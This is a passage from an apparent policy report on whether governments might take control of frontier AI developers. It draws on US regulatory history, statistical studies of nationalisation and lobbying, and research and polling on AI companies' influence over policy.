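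In early 2026 the administration planned to sell part of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which underpinned roughly 70% of American home loans. Critics warned that the sale could upset financial markets, according to Michigan Public's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026). In October the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, put off a decision on ownership until 2027 or 2028 and said the priority was to keep homebuyers' borrowing costs from rising. *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) reported that the effort to privatise the companies had collapsed by mid-November.

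Private shareholders still hold and trade stock in both companies, but they have no say in how the companies are run, and the Treasury has a claim of about $388 billion that comes before theirs. The FHFA remains both regulator and conservator, so the same agency sets the safety rules and controls the companies that must follow them.

### Electricity and weapons

Private electric utilities have survived for more than a century alongside publicly owned ones. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, proposed state regulation in 1898, partly because he feared that cities would otherwise build their own power plants. Wisconsin and New York set up commissions with authority over electricity in 1907, and most other states followed. The commissions gave utilities local monopolies and, in exchange, set their prices to cover approved costs and a fair return on the money invested.

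This formula rewards spending on equipment. If a commission allows a 10% return and a utility can raise money at 7%, every extra $100 million of equipment earns its shareholders about $3 million a year, whether or not customers need it. Commissions can refuse to count wasteful spending, but the utility knows much more than they do about what its network needs.

State commissions also couldn't control companies that operated across state lines. By the early 1930s a few holding companies, which owned utilities through many layers of other companies, controlled most of the private industry. Some had borrowed recklessly, and Insull's collapsed in 1932. Congress responded in 1935 with a law that broke up the most complicated holding companies, despite an enormous industry campaign against it. Senate investigators discovered that one company had sent Congress thousands of telegrams in the names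 of people who hadn't agreed to them. Even a rich and well-organised industry may be unable to block a law after a public disaster, as Peltzman's model would predict.

Congress expanded public power at the same time. It had created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams and sell electricity, and in 1939 the Authority and local governments bought out the main private utility in Tennessee for about $78 million. President Roosevelt wanted public power to serve as a yardstick, so that people could compare private companies' prices with what it cost a public body to produce electricity. A yardstick addresses the problem Laffont and Tirole identified, because a government that runs part of an industry does not depend entirely on companies to learn what things cost. Critics disputed the comparison because public power paid lower taxes and borrowed more cheaply.

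Roughly seven in ten American electricity customers still buy from an investor-owned utility. The arrangement is stable by most standards, but it hasn't prevented corruption. In 2021 the Ohio utility FirstEnergy admitted that it had paid millions of dollars to a political group controlled by the speaker of the state's House of Representatives in exchange for a law that subsidised two nuclear plants. Prosecutors put the scheme at about $60 million and the subsidy at more than $1 billion. Ohio later repealed the subsidy, and a jury convicted the speaker.

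Weapons makers also remain private, though what their owners control is less clear. During the Second World War the US government paid for most new arms factories and hired companies to run them. Afterwards it sold or leased many of the factories to those companies. In November 1969 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The New York Times Magazine* that the big specialised weapons companies were in practice already public bodies. The Pentagon was their main customer, supplied much of their working capital and owned many of their plants. In his view, calling them private mostly let them lobby, fund campaigns and avoid the scrutiny a public agency would face. He wanted the government to buy out the shareholders and run the companies openly as public enterprises.

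The companies did depend on the state, as Galbraith argued, but nationalising them wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem he described. Workers at government arsenals and shipyards also lobby, as do the members of Congress who represent them. The Pentagon could already decide which weapons it bought and on what terms, so owning the companies would have added little to its control while making it much more responsible for their failures.

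Two years later Lockheed, one of the largest of these companies, ran out of money. Congress guaranteed $250 million of bank loans to it, a measure the Senate approved by a single vote. The company stayed private and repaid the loans. After the Cold War, military spending fell and the Pentagon encouraged mergers. A Pentagon review in 2022 counted five main aerospace and defence contractors, down from 51 in the 1990s. With fewer suppliers, each one is harder to punish or replace, so the state has in some ways become more dependent on the companies since Galbraith wrote.

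### Nuclear power and aircraft

Civil nuclear power began as a state monopoly. A 1946 law gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all nuclear material and reactors, and a 1954 law let private companies build and run their own reactors. The commission had to both encourage this new industry and keep it safe. In 1957 Congress capped the companies' liability for accidents, because insurers wouldn't cover the full risk and utilities wouldn't build without cover.

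The Atomic Energy Commission's duties to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety conflicted. A federal court ruled in 1971 that the commission had failed to take environmental law seriously when it licensed plants. At hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts said they doubted its emergency cooling standards. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, and research and promotion to a separate agency. It did so partly because of distrust of the old regulator and partly because officials wanted a stronger energy research programme after the 1973 oil embargo.

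The split removed an obvious conflict of interest but didn't immediately make the new regulator effective. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission sharply criticised both the plant's operator and the four-year-old regulator. Rules then became much stricter, but the plants stayed in private hands. Utilities also set up their own inspection body, since an accident at one plant could shut all of them.

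The legal separation between regulating nuclear power and promoting it has lasted for half a century, but the pressure to promote the industry has returned. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change its mission statement so that safety regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 a presidential order called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months. Faster decisions may well be sensible, since the old process was slow and expensive. But separating the two duties by law can't stop later politicians from asking the safety agency to give more weight to growth.

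The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. For decades it has relied on manufacturers' employees to do many of the checks, acting for the FAA while working for the company. Flying became extremely safe under this system, which is the main argument for it.

The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in March 2019, killing 157. In both, software that most pilots had never heard of repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main problems named in the committee's report: pressure to build the plane quickly, faulty technical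 assumptions, concealment by Boeing, conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who represented the FAA, and Boeing's influence over how the FAA supervised it. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the report's finding of "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

Democratic staff wrote that report, and other investigators judged the system less harshly. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and had contributed to the country's safety record. Both findings can be true, because delegation can work well on average and still fail when the company is in a hurry and has a reason to play down a change. That is when the regulator most needs to know about the change, but the FAA can't review a risk carefully if the people who understand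 it have described it as minor.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and companies must disclose more about critical software. The FAA also took back the final safety sign-off for each new 737 MAX. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited how many Boeing could build. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of the final sign-offs. Proposals for private auditors of AI developers face a similar problem if the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

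### Which takeovers ended

In these cases, accidents led to stricter regulation but not to state control. After Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes, the government already had an agency it could strengthen, and the owners could still pay for repairs. Governments took over when officials thought that war, bankruptcy or a strike had left private companies unable to keep an essential service running. This suggests that an AI accident would lead to tougher rules first, if a capable regulator already exists. Without one, officials may have fewer options short of taking control.

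Federal control of the telephones and railways ended within about two years. The laws that authorised it applied only to the war, the companies were still able to operate on their own, and angry customers gave politicians a reason to end it. Conrail took eleven years to return to private ownership because the government had to rebuild the business before anyone would buy it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have no fixed date for release from government control, the Treasury profits from them, and a mistake in releasing them could raise mortgage payments for millions of voters.

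An expiry date tied to an emergency helps only if the emergency ends. Wilson's government could point to an armistice, but rivalry with China over AI has no obvious end, so a law tied to that rivalry could keep officials in charge indefinitely. A fixed date that only a vote of Congress could extend would be a better safeguard.

Bankruptcy could lead to longer state control than a security scare would. An AI developer with huge spending commitments, such as Anthropic, could get into trouble if its revenue stopped growing, and by then hospitals, banks and the armed forces might depend on its models. The government could guarantee the company's loans, as it did for Lockheed, or take control, as it did with Fannie Mae. However, other developers would presumably want to buy a failed company's computing power and hire its staff, whereas few buyers could take over a national mortgage system.

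None of the takeovers simply replaced owners with officials. Telephone executives ran the network for the Post Office, and railway shareholders kept a guaranteed income. When private control returned, the companies often had better terms than before. State control therefore does not reliably end corporate influence.

### How far the cases apply to AI

These seven industries were chosen because they are well known and instructive, so they can't show how often regulated private ownership survives. Historians pay less attention to industries in which nothing dramatic happened, and including those would probably make regulated private ownership look more stable. The cases also can't cleanly separate the causes of takeovers, because almost every takeover involved several pressures at once, and the contrast between the railways in the two world wars is only a single comparison.

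The focus on American cases matters even more, because in 1919 they might have suggested that governments soon reverse takeovers. Janson and Yoo note that every other major country had put its telephones under public ownership by 1913. Britain nationalised its telephones in 1911 and kept them for about seventy years before selling them in the 1980s. The American record is more relevant to AI because most AI developers are American, but it depended on a Congress willing to take power back from a president of either party.

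These industries also changed slowly enough for lawmakers to correct their mistakes. The ICC waited nineteen years for the power to set maximum rates, and the telephone network that Burleson returned in 1919 had changed little in the year he controlled it. After a year under government control, an AI developer might get back obsolete models and find that its best researchers had left.

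## Statistical studies of takeovers, state shareholdings and business influence

Case histories can't show how often governments take over companies, so some researchers have tried to count every case or compare hundreds of them. Hardly any of those cases closely resemble an AI developer.

### How often governments take companies over

In 1984 Stephen Kobrin, a scholar of multinational companies, published the standard count of expropriations, covering 79 developing countries from 1960. He counted acts, defining each as the forced divestment of any number of foreign firms in one industry, one country and one year, so a government that seized twenty copper mines in a year added only one to the total. His database, which later researchers extended to 1985, lists 598 acts, or about one per country every three and a half years.

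This average is misleading because a few regimes carried out most of the acts. Of the more than 300 regimes that ruled these countries, 28 carried out 374 acts, or about 13 each, while the others averaged less than one.

Expropriations peaked in the mid-1970s and then fell sharply. Kobrin expected the decline to continue. Minor (1994) extended the count to 1992, agreed with him, and thought expropriation was unlikely to become a serious source of conflict again in the near future. But Hajzler, in *Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments*, counted expropriations across all developing countries from 1993 to 2006 and found that they had been rising since the mid-1990s, though they were still rarer than in the 1970s. Foreign firms in mining and petroleum were especially vulnerable.

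Kobrin's explanation for the decline is more relevant to AI than his numbers. He thought governments seized foreign companies to control them, and had less need to as their officials became better at taxing and regulating. If he was right, seizures can become rarer while state control grows. None of these counts would include soft nationalisation.

They also can't provide a rate for established democracies, because they leave out rich countries and companies that belonged to a country's own citizens. The known cases in rich democracies suggest that takeovers come in sudden waves, with long quiet periods between them. Britain's Labour government took over coal, railways, electricity, gas and steel between 1947 and 1951. In 1982 France nationalised five large industrial groups and most of its remaining private banks. Both governments had promised this before winning an election, and both compensated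 the owners. In some industries state ownership was normal. Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, show that 12 of the 15 governments then in the European Union still owned at least part of their country's main telephone company in 1998.

The seven regulated US industries described earlier allow a very rough estimate of how often the federal government takes over an industry's main companies. Their combined years of regulated private ownership come to a little over 600, and such takeovers happened four times in those years. That is about a 6% chance per decade for any one industry. This is probably too high for a typical industry, since these seven have unusually eventful histories and two of the four takeovers happened in the same war.

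### When governments nationalise oil

In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied oil nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006. Governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. Their theoretical model gives the same result, even though nationalisation is inefficient in the model.

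A high oil price can tempt a government into a wasteful seizure. Suppose a foreign company's oil field is worth 80 to the government in an ordinary year and 160 when the price doubles. Keeping the trust of foreign investors is worth 120 in both cases, because the government expects the price to fall again. The government therefore leaves the company alone in ordinary years and seizes the field when the price doubles.

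The researchers measured institutions in two ways, by how far other bodies constrained the executive and by how democratic the country was. According to a VoxEU article on an earlier version of the work, both measures gave the same result. The result also held when the researchers compared each country with itself in other years. This matters because Norway and Libya differ in many lasting ways that could affect nationalisation, and comparing Libya with itself holds most of those differences constant.

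Comparing a country with itself over time doesn't rule out reverse causation, where the supposed effect is really the cause. A president might seize the oil industry and use the money to pack the courts and buy off the legislature. Weak institutions and nationalisation would then appear together in the data, although the nationalisation came first. The finding about prices is less open to this problem, because most oil producers are too small to move the world price.

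Another study of expropriation, *Crisis and contract breach*, found strong evidence that crises make governments less likely to expropriate, and some evidence that governments expropriate much less when they depend on international bodies such as the World Bank. The finding about crises seems to contradict the American cases, in which war and bankruptcy led to takeovers. But a poor country in a crisis may need foreign investors and lenders more than usual, whereas the American government was trying to keep railways and mortgage lending going at home.

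### How much control governments keep when they sell

Governments sold many companies in the 1980s and 1990s but often kept control of them. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2008) examined 141 companies in developed countries that governments had at least partly sold on the stock market by the end of 1996. It looked for control through votes, including votes that a government held through other companies. In 1996, for example, German public authorities appeared to own only 1.77% of the airline Lufthansa directly, but they controlled 50.7% of its votes when shares held by state-controlled banks and companies were included. The study also looked for golden shares, which are special rights such as a veto over who may buy the company.

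Governments had a large block of votes or a golden share in 65.2% of the companies at the end of 1996 and in 62.4% at the end of 2000. In 2000, the state was still the largest shareholder in about 30% of the companies, with an average of 52% of the votes.

The word "control" overstates the government's power over some of the other companies. Bortolotti and Faccio counted any legal limit on outside ownership as a golden share, and also any rule that the headquarters must stay in the country. Of the 104 companies whose prospectuses they obtained, 62.5% had a golden share in this broad sense, but only 39% gave the government special powers such as a veto or the right to appoint directors. Many governments could therefore block a buyer without being able to decide what the company made.

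The sample is also limited to companies in which the state had been a shareholder, so the study shows how reluctantly governments give up control but not how often they take control of companies that were originally privately owned.

Keeping control of a privatised company also seems to oblige a government to support it. In a companion paper, Bortolotti and Faccio (2006) found signs that privatised companies still under government control received bailouts more often.

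### When a government regulates a company it partly owns

European telephone companies offer a direct test of whether a government can fairly regulate a company in which it owns shares. In the late 1990s, a new telephone company had to pay the old national one a per-minute fee for calls to the old company's customers. National regulators had the final say over the fee. A high fee hurt the new company and helped the old one, which also benefited any government that owned shares in the old company.

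Edwards and Waverman compared these fees in 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2003, using 101 yearly observations. They also scored each regulator's independence from government on 12 formal features, such as fixed terms of office, funding from industry fees and a role for the legislature in appointments. In their preferred estimate, a wholly state-owned company whose regulator had average independence received 0.38 eurocents a minute more than it would have under private ownership. That is more than a third of the average fee of 1.07 eurocents.

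One additional feature of regulatory independence removed nearly all of the advantage, reducing it by 0.34 eurocents. In a simpler version of the analysis, the advantage was 0.46 eurocents and one additional feature reduced it by 0.20, so a regulator would need at least two more features to remove nearly all of it. Where the state owned no shares, independence had no detectable effect on the fee.

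These estimates are less precise than the 101 observations suggest, because fees and institutions often stayed the same from one year to the next. When Edwards and Waverman used only the first and last years, they found effects of similar size but with weaker statistical support. They also tried to correct for hidden causes that might affect both independence and fees, but their correction used a ranking built from the independence scores, so it may not have removed the problem.

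A regulator's formal independence can also differ from its independence in practice. Britain scored only moderately on formal independence, although most experts considered it the EU's best example of independent telephone regulation. Edwards and Waverman suspect that countries with weak traditions of independence write stronger formal rules to reassure investors.

The model assumes that the favour grows in proportion to the government's stake. A 5% stake, the size OpenAI has reportedly discussed, would then raise the fee by only 0.02 eurocents. This is reassuring if the government mainly cares about the value of its shares, but much less so if it wants the shares to influence the company.

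### What a political connection is worth

Former officials make up a large part of the American lobbying business. They might earn more than other lobbyists because they know more about policy, or because they know the right people. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates these explanations by studying lobbyists who used to work for a senator. When that senator leaves office, the lobbyist loses a connection but keeps their knowledge of policy.

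The study used the reports that lobbying firms had to file every six months from 1998 to 2008. In that time, 88 lobbyists lost a connection to a senator and 145 lost one to a member of the House of Representatives. The study compared these lobbyists' revenue with that of lobbyists whose former employers, from the same party and chamber, had stayed in office. Losing a senator reduced revenue by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for the typical former staffer. Revenue fell within six months and was still about 20% lower after three years.

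Losing a member of the House had no statistically significant effect on average. But the loss was large when the departing politician sat on a powerful committee:

| Departing politician's committee | Fall in lobbyist's revenue |
|---|---|
| Senate Finance | 36% |
| Senate Appropriations | 31% |
| House Ways and Means | 35% |

Reverse causation is possible here too, though unlikely. A lobbyist whose business is failing might raise less money for the senator's campaign and so contribute to a defeat, but revenue was normal in the senator's last six months in office, which included the election, and fell only afterwards.

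Blanes i Vidal and colleagues show that clients pay for access, but they had no direct evidence that clients got better laws in return. Clients might overpay, or might want only an early warning of what Congress plans to do. The reports also leave out people who influence politicians without registering as lobbyists, a group that Draca has since studied. If some lobbyists moved into unregistered work after their senator left office, their income fell by less than the reports show.

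### Whose comments change a rule

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before making it final. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

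This could be evidence of capture, but companies may also send better comments. A firm that will have to follow a rule is likely to notice an impossible deadline or an unclear definition, and an agency that fixes the mistake serves the public as well as the firm.

Selection is a further problem, which arises when the cases a researcher can observe differ systematically from the missing ones. If companies wrote comments only when they had heard that an agency was already willing to change its mind, their comments would appear very effective even if officials never read them. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns aimed at agencies, raises the similar possibility that groups decide whether to mobilise the public partly by how likely they think they are to succeed.

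Comments also come late in the process. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee 2012) examines private conversations between lobbyists and regulators that take place before an agency proposes a rule. At that stage, a lobbyist can try to shape the proposal or keep the subject off the agenda. If a company blocks a rule before it is proposed, nobody comments on it, so a study of comments will miss what may be the company's biggest success.

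Later research partly supports the finding of a business advantage. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examines more than 1,500 rules reviewed by the White House budget office, which checks important rules before agencies issue them. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

But the advantage varies. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), a study of 40 rules, found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Presidential attention had no such effect. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar said she had found that agencies were especially responsive to coalitions that brought together different kinds of organisations.

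### Which findings apply to frontier AI

The evidence on golden shares probably applies best to AI developers, because it includes companies with military value. At Thomson-CSF, the French defence electronics company now called Thales, nobody could hold more than a set share without a minister's approval, and a government representative could veto any board decision. British Aerospace also had a golden share. Countries with a common-law tradition, such as Britain, tended to use these rights instead of keeping large shareholdings. This suggests that an American government worried about an AI developer might be content with a veto over its sale or its foreign owners. But the European governments wrote these rights into the terms of sale when they privatised the companies. The American government never owned the AI developers, so it would need a statute or a deal with them to get the same rights.

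The oil findings apply only partly to AI. A leap in AI capability resembles a jump in the oil price because both suddenly make a company more valuable to the government. But oil prices usually fall again, so a government has a reason to act while they are high. It wouldn't have the same reason to hurry after a leap in AI capability, which may be permanent. The finding on institutions is more useful. The United States can't rely on its long history as a stable democracy to prevent nationalisation, because the risk rose within a country when its own institutions weakened.

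The telephone study gives a good reason to keep an AI developer's regulator separate from the officials who manage the state's shares in that developer. Its numbers don't apply to AI, because telephone fees are easy to measure and compare across countries, but nobody has a similar measure of whether a regulator was too lenient about a model's release.

AI developers can presumably buy access to Congress from lobbyists, as clients in every industry do. The largest developers may not need to, since their chief executives can speak to senators and the president directly. The closest comparison for a sector with a few very large firms is mobile telephony, where Faccio and Zingales found that operators with better political connections got rules that restricted competition. They also found that more democratic governments wrote more competitive rules. However, this evidence concerns prices and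 market entry, and a developer's influence over safety rules could work differently.

The research on comments matters less for now because the federal government has few binding rules on frontier AI to comment on. If it writes more, close attention from Congress might limit developers' influence over the published text. Developers would still have an advantage in the private discussions beforehand, when officials most need their technical knowledge.

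AI's record is too short to replace these comparisons. Suppose five American developers have each operated for four years without officials taking over their main decisions. Even if each company faced an equal and independent risk, that record would be statistically compatible with a yearly risk anywhere from nearly zero to about 14%. At 14% a year, a company would have a 78% chance of coming under state control within ten years. The uncertainty is larger still because one war or one act of Congress could affect all five companies at once.

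## Interviews, document studies and polls on who shapes AI policy

Frontier AI is too new to study with the statistical methods that worked for the oil and telephone industries. Researchers have instead interviewed policy experts about who influences AI policy, read documents by companies and officials, and tallied what newspapers report. Pollsters have asked the public what it wants.

### Seventeen interviews

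In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) analysed 17 interviews with AI policy experts. Kevin Wei conducted the interviews in January and February 2024, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The team found the experts through their employers, published lists of AI specialists, web searches and referrals, and tried to include people with different politics. Two interviews were with congressional staffers, one current and one former; five were with researchers; six were with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations; and four were with people at European or British think tanks. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. This excluded people with a stake in the answers, but also those who know most about what companies tell officials in private.

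Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, and laws that put duties on businesses that use a model rather than on its developer. Only three discussed using regulation to hold back competitors, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One of the two argued that developers had yet to commercialise their products, a reason that no longer holds given the size of Anthropic's revenue.

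Wei showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy. These came up most often:

| Channel | What it covers | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Steering research through funding and computing power | 10 |
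| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and admired executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles, joint events and close ties with journalists | 7 |

Companies set the agenda in several ways. They tell officials that regulation would make America lose its race with China. They publish their own safety policies, which become the starting point for legislation. They also steer discussions toward technical detail, where they know more than anyone else. A former congressional staffer compared these discussions to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

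The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. Agenda-setting is also a broad category that most people would recognise on a list. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had. They said little about enforcement because hardly any general-purpose AI rules were in force. That omission matters more now that California and the EU have laws to enforce.

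### Safety research as an argument against rules

Later researchers have looked for agenda-setting in documents. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety research to steer lawmakers towards voluntary rules. A developer promises to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. It describes the tests as rigorous, since the promise would otherwise be worth little. But when a legislature proposes binding rules, the developer says the science of testing is too young. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told California in 2024 that this "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The large developers also help pay for outside research to improve the tests, which gives the voluntary system more credibility while lawmakers wait.

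Yew and Judge also describe techniques that can prevent regulators from applying a rule to a company. In 2021 Google commented on a draft of the EU's AI Act that would have given regulators direct access to training data. Google argued that such access would be difficult for systems that learn from data without the company collecting it in one place.

Yew and Judge don't claim that these safety and privacy techniques fail. They infer the techniques' political use from public statements and give no evidence that any official changed a decision. Developers' two claims about testing can both be true, because a test might be good enough to guide a company's own precautions but too unreliable to justify a fine. I would find the developers' argument more convincing if they said how good the tests must become before a law could rely on them.

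Academics make similar arguments, and some have company ties. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, looked at a 2024 article that called for AI policy based on science and evidence. Five of its seventeen authors, including a vice-president of Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. The affiliations don't make the article wrong, but a legislator reading it would want to know about them.

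*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) looks for shared assumptions in six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. It sorts statements from the hearings into themes, with particular attention to ideas of the public interest that come from industry. This method can show that senators and executives talk about AI in the same way, but not who persuaded whom.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

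If companies overwhelm agencies with technical material, their public comments should contain a lot of it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026) on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments.

Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Compared with businesses, universities cited research articles about eight times as often, and trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often. Companies may be leaving legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

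Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite their own work. More than half of the 779 commenters did so at least once, and 38 of them, including civil society groups and universities as well as companies, made 55% of the self-citations. But 64% of businesses' self-citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% of universities'.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone do little to support the idea that industry captures regulators through information. They add that companies calling for evidence-based policy supply less evidence than their critics. But citations are a poor measure of the information that only a developer has, because a company can describe an unpublished test result without citing anything. The business category also covers all kinds of companies, and frontier developers are a small part of it.

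Research by Love on 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Yackee's work on earlier rules suggested that a company may have more influence by talking to officials before they propose a rule than by commenting afterwards.

### Counting influence in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to catalogue how AI companies influence policy. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news stories about AI regulation. Using these discussions and earlier research, the team listed 27 mechanisms in five groups, including lobbying, political donations, funding research and ignoring existing laws.

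They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They picked 25 at random from 100 that the experts had collected. The other 75 came from Reuters, which an earlier analysis of news sites had rated the most reliable source. These covered three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. A search for those periods returned 24,629 results, which the team narrowed to 181 suitable Reuters stories and then sampled to get the 75.

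Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. Because they agreed so little at first, another team might well have produced a different count.

Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances in total. Efforts to shape public debate or expert knowledge appeared in 55 of the articles. The other leading category, which they call elusion of law, mostly covered companies that disregarded laws on competition, privacy, copyright or labour, or interpreted them in contentious ways. About half of the articles also contained an argument that justified industry's position, most commonly that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or creates red tape (15).

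These numbers measure what journalists report, which can be very different from how much influence companies have. Suppose companies make 90 private approaches to officials, of which 45 succeed, and run ten public campaigns, of which one succeeds. If journalists cover all ten campaigns but find out about only two of the private approaches, a count of press reports would make campaigns look five times as common as private approaches, although private approaches produced 45 of the 46 successes.

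The study's results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but in only 3% of the Reuters sample. The average number of mechanisms in a Reuters article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three in early 2025. Companies may have become more aggressive, or reporters may have paid more attention to them after a change of American president.

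Some of the 27 mechanisms are also weak evidence of influence over rules. A company that breaks copyright law hasn't necessarily affected what the law says. If a minister says that regulation harms innovation, the coders can record a government adopting industry's framing, even though she may have thought so for years. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their advice that policymakers treat capture as an emergency is hard to justify from this count alone. The list is more useful as a guide to what other researchers could look for.

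### Trust in companies and in government

American polls find little trust in either AI companies or the government. In February 2026 Pew Research Center asked US adults how much confidence they had in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and in American companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government. Answers about the government probably depend a good deal on who is president, so they are weaker evidence of how people would view an independent regulator.

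CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026. Respondents tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves, and more wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it. However, another CBS News poll found that most Americans doubted government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports on a 2026 Fox News poll that asked voters to choose whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat. More chose Big Tech, though Republicans and independents were evenly split.

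People may hold both doubts because they would prefer that someone else regulate AI. In an October 2026 survey, Americans most trusted independent experts from outside both government and the industry to do so, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Wei's interviews suggest that such experts may be hard to find because so much AI research depends on company money and computing power.

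### Support for regulation

The same Navigator Research survey found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025 and included 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. Navigator is a progressive group, but other pollsters get similar results. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported that in a May Fox News poll of registered voters, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% said it was very urgent.

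In an AP-NORC poll from September, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

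Respondents could agree with any of these statements without giving anything up. The AP-NORC question let people rate every goal as important, so they didn't have to choose between safety and, for example, cheaper or better products. That matters when goals conflict, as they did in the CBS poll. Most respondents thought America needed to develop AI faster than China, while many wanted development to slow down and very few wanted to stop it altogether. A politician could cite that poll for or against a strict licensing law.

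There is less recent polling from elsewhere. Birhane and colleagues cite a British survey in which 72% of respondents said that stronger regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

### Support for public ownership

Answers about ownership vary much more with the wording. In August 2025, when the US government was taking a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, Napolitan News Service (2025) asked voters about government shareholdings in general and about Intel. The Washington Times (2025) published results from a different pollster, whose question mentioned national security and taxpayers' money. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports on a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults by the polling firm Verasight about making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to do this, and TechRadar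 gives the result when the question mentioned him.

| What the question described | Date | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| A significant federal stake in a private company | August 2025 | 23% |
| The federal stake in Intel | August 2025 | 43% |
| A stake in national security companies that receive taxpayer support | August 2025 | 62% |
| Half of AI companies' stock in a public fund | June 2026 | 69% |
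| The same plan, linked to Sanders | June 2026 | 64% |

Only the last two questions are about AI, and the polls differ in samples and wording, but a threefold difference in support is too large to ignore. It may be because people like the idea of receiving some of the profits but don't want officials running companies. This would match the distinction between cash-flow rights and control rights, though none of these polls tested it directly. Voters also wanted the government to sell its Intel shares as quickly as possible, by 43% to 32%. A CNBC poll in July 2026, a month after Verasight's result, found voters wary of government ownership, according to Opinion Today (2026).

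The Verasight survey found even more support for regulatory powers than for the fund. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* reports that 89% wanted companies to disclose their internal safety tests and 81% wanted the government to be able to block AI systems it considers too risky.

### Quiet politics

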